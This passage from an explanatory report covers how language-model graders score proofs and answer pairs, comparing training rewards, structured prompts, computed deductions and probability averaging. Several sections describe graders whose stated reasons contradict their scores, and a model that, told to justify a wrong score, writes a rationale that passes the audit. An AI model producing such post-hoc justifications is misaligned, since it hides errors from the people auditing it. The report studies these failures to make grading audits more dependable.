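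One possible cause is false alarms. A grader that objects to about half of the intact solutions will sometimes object to a sound step in an altered one, and so seem to have detected the planted error. When the graders picked the wrong step, it also tended to come before the altered one, as it would if they stopped at the first step that looked suspicious.

Some of the misses are less serious. Each grader was within two steps of the right place in 76% to 81% of the solutions where it reported an error. Changing one step can also break the link to the next, which still follows from the original version, so a grader that names the next step may have found a real gap.

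The graders raised fewer false alarms when they had less to search. In another test, Mittal and Arike showed them the solution only up to the altered step and asked whether that step followed. The graders rejected the altered step 83% to 95% of the time and the original step 10% to 30% of the time.

The graders were also poor at noticing missing reasoning. After the researchers deleted 70% of the middle steps, the graders gave average completeness scores between 2.9 and 3.3 out of 4, compared with a reference average of 2.2. The reference scores came from GPT-4.1, which had seen the deleted steps, rather than from people, so the exact size of the overestimate is uncertain.

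### Training a grader on reasons as well as verdicts

Developers often train graders by rewarding them when their verdict matches the human one. Any route to that verdict earns the same reward, including a guess based on style. Wang and colleagues compared this with a reward that also depends on the grader's reasons:

reward = reward for reasons × reward for verdict

The reward for the verdict is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward for reasons is a measure called average precision, which depends on where the matching reasons appear in the grader's list. For every rank k at which the grader's reason matches a human one, let P(k) be the share of its first k reasons that match. Then

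reward for reasons = sum of P(k) over the matching ranks / number of human reasons

Suppose people gave four reasons, and the grader's first and third reasons match two of them. P(1) is 1 because the first reason matches, and P(3) is 2/3 because two of the first three match. The reward for reasons is (1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42. The total reward is 0.42 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. With a right verdict, two matches at ranks 1 and 2 would earn 0.50, while two at ranks 4 and 5 would earn 0.16, so the grader learns to put the reasons that people gave at the top.

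This reward has the same problem with incomplete lists. A grader that picks the right answer for a valid reason the annotators missed, and matches none of theirs, earns 0, the same as if it had picked the wrong answer. The formula also doesn't penalise unmatched reasons at the end of the grader's list. Because training didn't limit the number of reasons, a grader could gain by adding guesses after its best ones.

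The researchers trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO, the method described earlier that makes the higher-scoring of several outputs more likely. They then tested them on RM-Bench, which checks whether graders notice subtle errors and resist differences in style, and JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs with objective labels. Accuracy, in percent, was:

| Model | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
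|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 83.6 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | Reasons × verdict | 86.7 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict only | 84.9 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Reasons × verdict | 87.1 | 82.0 |

The gains were 2 to 3 points on RM-Bench and 6 to 9 points on JudgeBench. Wang and colleagues also used the two 30B graders to train another model. That model scored 69.1% on creative-writing prompts when trained with the grader that had learned from reasons, and 62.0% when trained with the verdict-only grader. On hard general prompts, the difference was only 2 points, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

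The better accuracy may not come entirely from the content of the human reasons. If all eight sampled gradings of a pair have the right verdict, a verdict-only reward gives them the same score, but the reward for reasons can still rank them, much like the finer scores in the experiment on output order. Training another grader on equally detailed reasons from a language model would help show whether human reasons matter.

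Reason recovery on HelpSteer3 rose from 25% before training to 37% with the combined reward, and fell to 21% with the verdict-only reward. According to the paper, this dataset was used for both training and evaluation, so some of the 12-point gain may come from learning what these annotators tend to mention. On creative writing, which the training did not cover, recovery rose only from 23.9% to 25.3% with the combined reward, and fell to 16.8% with the verdict-only reward.

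The decline under verdict-only training may be the more important result. Before training, 93.6% of the grader's reasons cited specific evidence, such as the location of an error. Verdict-only training reduced this share to 45.4%, and the grader relied more on general claims, such as saying that one answer was more detailed. With the combined reward, the share was 98.7%. The two graders earned nearly the same reward for their verdicts throughout training, so a developer who monitored only that reward would not have noticed the difference.

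Multiplying the two rewards also affected whether the grader's reasons supported its own verdict. In an alternative version, Wang and colleagues added the rewards, weighting the reasons at 0.8 and the verdict at 0.2. The reasons in the example above would then earn 0.53 with a right verdict and 0.33 with a wrong one, so the grader could get most of the reward even when its verdict was wrong.

The grader trained on the sum was slightly more accurate, averaging 85.5% on the two benchmarks compared with 84.6% for the grader trained on the product. This difference may be noise, since giving the two rewards equal weight produced a lower RM-Bench score than using no reward for reasons. But the rationale contradicted the verdict in 16.5% of cases for the grader trained on the sum, compared with 0.9% for the one trained on the product. A grader can thus learn to state more of the reasons people give,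 and to pick the answer people prefer, without learning to make those reasons support its choice.

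## What makes scores follow from the stated reasons?

A score is certain to follow from a grader's stated findings only if a program computes it from them. The grader lists the flaws, and the program subtracts a fixed number of points for each, though the list can still be wrong. Researchers have tested other remedies, such as structured prompts, several drafts and averaged probabilities, mainly to see whether they make scores more accurate or more stable. They have rarely tested whether these remedies make the rationale support the score.

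### Structured reasoning and reference solutions

A free-form chain of thought lets a grader comment on whatever it notices first, while a structured prompt specifies what to check. For the invented proof about n³ − n, the prompt might require the grader to quote the lines that handle each of the three remainders, or write "absent", before it assigns points. A grader that follows this prompt can't skip remainder 2 without making a false statement that a reader can check.

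*Rethinking LLM Judges*, a study for the 2026 ICLR conference, tested free-form and deliberately structured reasoning on two sets of competition mathematics with human grades, Putnam-AXIOM-Grading and IMO-GradingBench. Free-form chain of thought often made grading less consistent and did not significantly affect performance. Structured reasoning recovered the agreement with human grades, and often raised it above the level graders reached without written reasoning. The pattern was strongest for models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek-R1.

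The study also tested three multi-step pipelines: G-Eval, Chain-of-Verification (the model writes and answers questions to check its own draft) and Debate (several copies of a model argue). All three consistently did worse than simpler strategies. The most dependable strategy was a single call that explicitly compares the student's solution with a reference answer. It ranked in the top three on all five models and first on three of them. It takes little compute, but someone has to supply the reference answer.

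*RefGrader* found that Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed better with human grades when it first derived a rubric for the problem from reference solutions and then graded in several steps. When it graded in one step, it reliably flagged incorrect solutions but struggled to award the right partial credit. The conflicting results may arise because a rubric gives the grader a more specific standard, whereas a debate between copies of a model only adds argument.

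The best strategy may also depend on the problem. *Mixture of Graders* compared 13 strategies on the same two benchmarks and found that, in hindsight, the best one for a given problem differed from the best default in 76% of cases. Chance alone could produce a figure that high, because if all 13 strategies were equally good and differed only at random, each would fail to come first on 12 out of 13 problems, or 92%. Better evidence comes from a small model that the researchers trained to pick a strategy for each problem. It reduced squared error by up to 27.8%, but training it required human grades.

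Structured reasoning doesn't always help, even when the grader has a reference solution. In *RealMath-Eval*, Gemini had one in its prompt, but requiring a written, step-by-step check increased its large errors. Comparing an answer with the reference should reveal what is missing, but the grader still has to decide how many points to deduct.

### Adding up the deductions in code

Fixed deductions take that decision away from the grader. Suppose another student forgets remainder 2 and also makes a small copying slip in remainder 1. The author of the rubric has set the prices in advance. A missing case costs 4 points, as in the first section, and a slip that doesn't affect the argument costs 1. The grader lists both flaws, and the program computes

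10 − 4 − 1 = 5

If the grader also gives an overall score, the program can compare the two numbers and flag any gap of more than 1 point. An overall score of 9 is 4 points too high for the listed flaws, so the program flags it. But the result depends on how the grader labels what it found:

| Flaws the grader lists | Computed score | Overall score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing case (−4), slip (−1) | 5 | 9 | Yes |
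| Minor omission (−1), slip (−1) | 8 | 9 | No |
| Slip (−1) | 9 | 9 | No |

The proof deserves a 5 in every row. In the second row, the grader noticed the missing case but called it minor, which is the same misjudgment as before, made in the label instead of the total. The arithmetic is now correct and the flag disappears. In the third row, the grader missed or excused the omission, and computing the total can't account for a flaw that isn't on the list.

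Descriptive labels leave graders less room than evaluative ones to give a score that doesn't follow from the stated reasons. A reader can check a label like "One of the required cases is absent" against the proof, and the rubric's author decides how many points to deduct for it. With a label like "Minor omission", the grader chooses the deduction. Descriptive labels take preparation, because people have to anticipate the flaws and agree on the deductions beforehand. If a flaw fits no label, a person has to decide how much to deduct.

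A program can also enforce rules that graders tend to relax, such as the cumulative rubric in *RealMath-Eval*, under which nothing after an error earns points. The grader would only need to name the first faulty line, as Gemini did in the trigonometry answer. But the score would then depend heavily on where the grader places the error. The graders that Mittal and Arike tested often named the wrong step, and a student would lose nearly all the points if the grader objected to a sound early line.

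The true/false grading described in the first section already computes totals outside the model. A developer's account from mpt.solutions, *Grading Written Answers with an LLM, Properly*, describes a working system of this kind. According to *Pensieve Grader* (2025), splitting a rubric into yes/no items is a common way to award partial credit in mathematics and physics, and some versions let the grader answer "unsure".

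### Does splitting up the rubric make scores more accurate?

No study appears to have graded the same proofs both with overall scores and with fixed deductions added up in code. The closest evidence is on splitting a rubric into separate criteria, and it is discouraging.

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five grading methods on four sets of expert-graded work, covering student essays, biology and attempts to make models produce harmful content. Breaking the rubric into separate criteria consistently did worse than simpler approaches. Giving the grader one complete rubric worked best, reducing the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points of the scale relative to the baseline graders. A list of items may help small models or tasks with many criteria, but had no consistent advantage overall.

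The result may not carry over to proofs. An expert's essay score is partly an overall impression, which a combination of separate judgments may fail to reproduce. When a rubric gives points for each step of a proof, the expert's score is the sum of those points. A developer might also accept slightly less accurate scores if each lost point had a stated reason that a student could contest.

Computed totals depend heavily on the labels that graders find hardest. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 653 requirements from 141 sets of instructions, with "yes", "partial" or "no" as the possible answers for each. Human annotators labelled 555 of the requirements "yes", 65 "no" and 33 "partial". A grader that always answered "yes" would be right 85% of the time and would never deduct a point. The models' accuracy on "partial" and "no" was less dependable than their overall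 results suggested, and every deduction comes from one of those two labels. Reasoning made the labels more accurate but did not consistently make them more stable.

The deductions also have to match the instructor's policy. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) tested six model configurations on seven discrete mathematics questions. The first prompt was too strict, and a more liberal policy on partial credit reduced the error for every model family. In *RealMath-Eval*, however, a prompt that encouraged charitable reading increased the error. Because a policy that corrects one grader can make another worse, the size of each deduction needs to be checked against a sample that the instructor has marked.

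### Arguing for every possible score

When a rubric can't specify the deduction for every flaw, the grader can weigh the arguments for several scores before choosing one. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) developed such a method, MABGrader, for proofs marked from 0 to 7. The model writes a justification for each of the eight grades, then acts as a reviewer and rates how fair each grade is, from 1 to 5.

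To decide which grades deserve a second look, the method borrows a rule from the "multi-armed bandit" problem, in which a gambler has to discover which of several slot machines pays best. Every grade gets one rating. After that, the next rating goes to the grade g with the highest value of

average rating + c · √(2 ln t / N_g)

Ratings are rescaled from 0 to 1, t is the round number, and N_g is the number of ratings the grade has already had. The constant c, set to 0.25, controls how readily the method returns to grades with few ratings. If a grade of 6 is always rated 4 out of 5 and the next-best grade, a grade of 5, was rated 3, the 6 gets four ratings before the 5 gets its second.

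The researchers made 48 test solutions by taking correct proofs of problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and adding errors that matched specific deductions in the marking scheme. The table compares MABGrader with a majority vote of 16 ordinary gradings that used the prompt from ProofGrader, an earlier system. Agreement is measured by quadratic weighted kappa, on which two human experts reached 0.76.

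| Grader | Agreement, majority vote | Agreement, MABGrader | Average error, majority vote | Average error, MABGrader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | 0.66 | −0.71 | −0.60 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.27 | 0.35 | +2.21 | +0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | 0.63 | +1.33 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | 0.57 | +1.89 | −0.98 |

MABGrader largely stopped Kimi and Gemini from scoring too high, but Qwen went from scoring almost 2 points too high to 1 point too low. Kimi's average error fell to nearly zero while its agreement stayed low, so many of its remaining errors must cancel out. The exact gains are uncertain because the test covered only 48 solutions to six problems.

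Every justification in this method is post hoc by design, since the model writes reasons for grades it hasn't chosen. But the ratings of those grades and their justifications determine the final grade, so the reasons can affect the outcome, which they can't do when a grader explains a score it has already given. The reviewer may still rely on its own impression of the proof. Ospanov and colleagues measured agreement with experts but did not measure whether the winning justification supports its grade. The method also needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, and it takes many calls per proof.

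Training can also teach a grader how many points to deduct for each flaw. The same researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on machine-written proofs in which each error had a set deduction. On proofs made the same way, its average over-grading fell from 3.2 points to 0.3 and its agreement rose from 0.02 to 0.35. The reward for human reasons described in the previous section instead trains a grader to find the reasons that people give.

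### Several drafts and a reviewer

When a grader writes several drafts, a reviewer can side with the best argument instead of the most common verdict.

*RTLC* ("Research, Teach-to-Learn, Critique"; Morandi, 2026) tested this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the 350 answer pairs of JudgeBench. A fixed prompt tells the model to study the material, explain it to a beginner, look for gaps in the explanation and then simplify it. The model produces ten independent drafts this way, each with a verdict. In a final call, it lists the drafts' strengths and weaknesses and gives its own verdict.

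| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Verdict only | 64.6% |
| One teaching-style draft | 74.0% |
| Majority vote of ten drafts | 77.7% |
| Review of ten drafts | 78.6% |

About two-thirds of the improvement came with the first draft. The verdict-only prompt allowed no reasoning, so much of that gain may come from reasoning before the verdict, whatever its style. In a small trial on 50 pairs, the teaching prompt beat three other prompts, including "let's think step by step", by 3 to 7 points. Morandi estimates that the required output format alone added about 3 points.

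The reviewer overruled the majority on 24 pairs and was right on 18 of them. The accuracy figures don't fit this apparently strong support for reading the arguments. Being right on 18 and wrong on 6 should add 12 correct verdicts, or 3.4 points, but the reported gain is 0.9 points, or 3 verdicts. The reviewer gave no readable verdict on about 5 pairs (1.4%), which counted as errors. Even if all of these replaced correct majority verdicts, the net gain would still be 7. A repeat on 100 pairs with three random seeds averaged 78.0% for the reviewer and 77.4% for the majority vote, which supports the smaller gain.

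The reviewer also can't have read the drafts in full. By the paper's token counts, the ten drafts totaled about 4,800 tokens, but the review call added only about 1,200 tokens of input. The reviewer may have chosen between shortened arguments, or mostly between verdicts.

The full method takes about 13 seconds per pair instead of 1.2. Morandi puts its cost at 47 times that of the basic prompt, though the output alone grows from about 5 tokens to 6,500. More drafts don't help with an error that all of them share. On some coding pairs, one program had the expected test outputs written into it, and all ten drafts missed this. A single draft with a self-critique reached only 70.4%, less than a single teaching-style draft without one.

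Combining scores without a reviewer can be cheaper. *An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2* (Lail, 2026) found that ensemble scoring raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9.8 points at five times the cost, while adding criteria written for the task raised it by 3.0 points at almost no cost. But an ensemble leaves the developer with several rationales, none of which has to support the combined score.

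### Averaging the model's probabilities

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, took up G-Eval's idea of averaging over the probabilities behind the score. Their method asks for a score on a 100-point scale instead of a 5-point one, reads the probability of each possible score, makes these add up to 1, and takes the mean. It then converts the result back to the original scale. (The printed formula applies an exponential to the probabilities themselves, which would make 100 scores almost equally likely, so the researchers presumably applied it to the model's raw outputs.)

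To compare two answers, TrustJudge has the grader judge them in both orders and adds up the probabilities for each answer. In an invented example, the grader gives A a probability of 0.60 and B 0.30 when A comes first, and B 0.50 and A 0.40 when B comes first, with 0.10 for a tie each time. The usual method records a tie because the two verdicts contradict each other. TrustJudge picks A, whose total is 1.00 against 0.80 for B.

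Using answers to questions from MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, the researchers measured the share of answer pairs whose separate scores disagree with the direct comparison. They also measured the share of five-answer groups with contradictory comparisons, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

| Grader | Score conflicts, printed score | Score conflicts, simple probability average | Score conflicts, TrustJudge | Contradictory groups, usual method | Contradictory groups, TrustJudge |
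|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% | 29.5% | 29.2% | 54.7% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% | 37.0% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% | 15.8% | 14.9% | 15.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 23.2% | 22.6% | 24.3% | 6.0% |

Most of the drop in score conflicts came from the averaging itself. Part of the drop follows from the definition of a conflict, because two equal scores count as one whenever the comparison has a winner, and averages are rarely equal. Fewer ties also leave fewer contradictions among ties. However, the verdicts did become somewhat more accurate. The share of comparisons that exactly matched the human-checked label rose from 78.7% to 81.5% for GPT-4o, and from 72.1% to 78.9% for the smallest Llama.

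Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, adds little overhead if the developer can read those probabilities, but it makes scores agree with other scores rather than with the stated reasons. Suppose a grader writes that the proof omits remainder 2, then gives a probability of 0.6 to a score of 9 and 0.4 to a score of 6. The mean is 7.8, which is closer to the correct score of 6 than the printed 9 would be, but the rationale still supports a 6 under the rubric and gives no reasons for a 7.8.

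### What to do with a flagged grading

When an audit flags a mismatch, either the rationale or the score may be wrong. If a grader correctly reports that a remainder of 2 is missing but gives a 9, the score needs to change. If it invents an algebra error but still gives the correct score of 6, lowering the score to 3 to match the rationale would make the score wrong. Sometimes neither needs to change, because auditors raise false alarms.

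Rewriting the rationale to fit the score is the worst response. A model told to justify the 9 could easily write that remainder 2 "follows the same pattern, so the omission is minor". The grading would then pass the audit, because an audit of rewritten rationales measures how well the model can write justifications. The score would still be 3 points too high, and the developer would have deleted the only visible evidence of the error.

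Re-grading is safer if the new call sees only the work and the rubric, because an earlier score or rationale could influence it. A different model is preferable, since runs of the same model can share a mistake. The developer should also keep the original grading, and shouldn't repeat the call until the rationale and score match. For example, a grader might report the proof's missing case but give a 9 in 50% of runs, excuse it and give a 10 in 30%, and report it and give the correct 6 in 20%. If the developer discards the mismatched 9s, 60% of the accepted scores are 10s, which are further from the correct score than the 9s were, and the audit won't flag them because their rationales match.

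Some cases need a human reviewer, including those where a re-grade differs by more than the rubric's tolerance, the work has a flaw for which the rubric sets no deduction, or the score is close to a pass mark. The locked-evidence protocol described earlier would at least give the reviewer fixed quotations to check. A reviewer who marks the work before reading the grader's rationale is also less likely to adopt its reasoning.

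*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes how MathArena, a platform that evaluates models on mathematics, graded solutions to competition proofs. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each scored every solution. If they agreed within one point on the seven-point scale, the team took the lowest score, because in its experience LLM graders are too generous. Human reviewers could read the models' explanations, which sped up their work but may have swayed them. Small faults in the rubric's wording often misled the graders and were a major source of disagreement with the human grades. If many flags concern the same question, it therefore makes sense to correct its rubric and re-grade every answer, including those that passed.

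Comparing students' answers can reveal errors that no single grading shows, such as two students losing different numbers of points for the same omission. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* recommends auditing across submissions in this way and having a human approve the grades. In *Grade Like a Human* (2024), researchers altered some students' scores at random, and a model that reviewed the results could detect anomalies, more accurately when the researchers regrouped the answers. Random changes are probably easier to spot than a grader's own mistakes, which tend to come with plausible reasons.

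People should also check a random sample of the gradings that no audit flagged, because a rationale can support its score and still be based on an error the grader made up.
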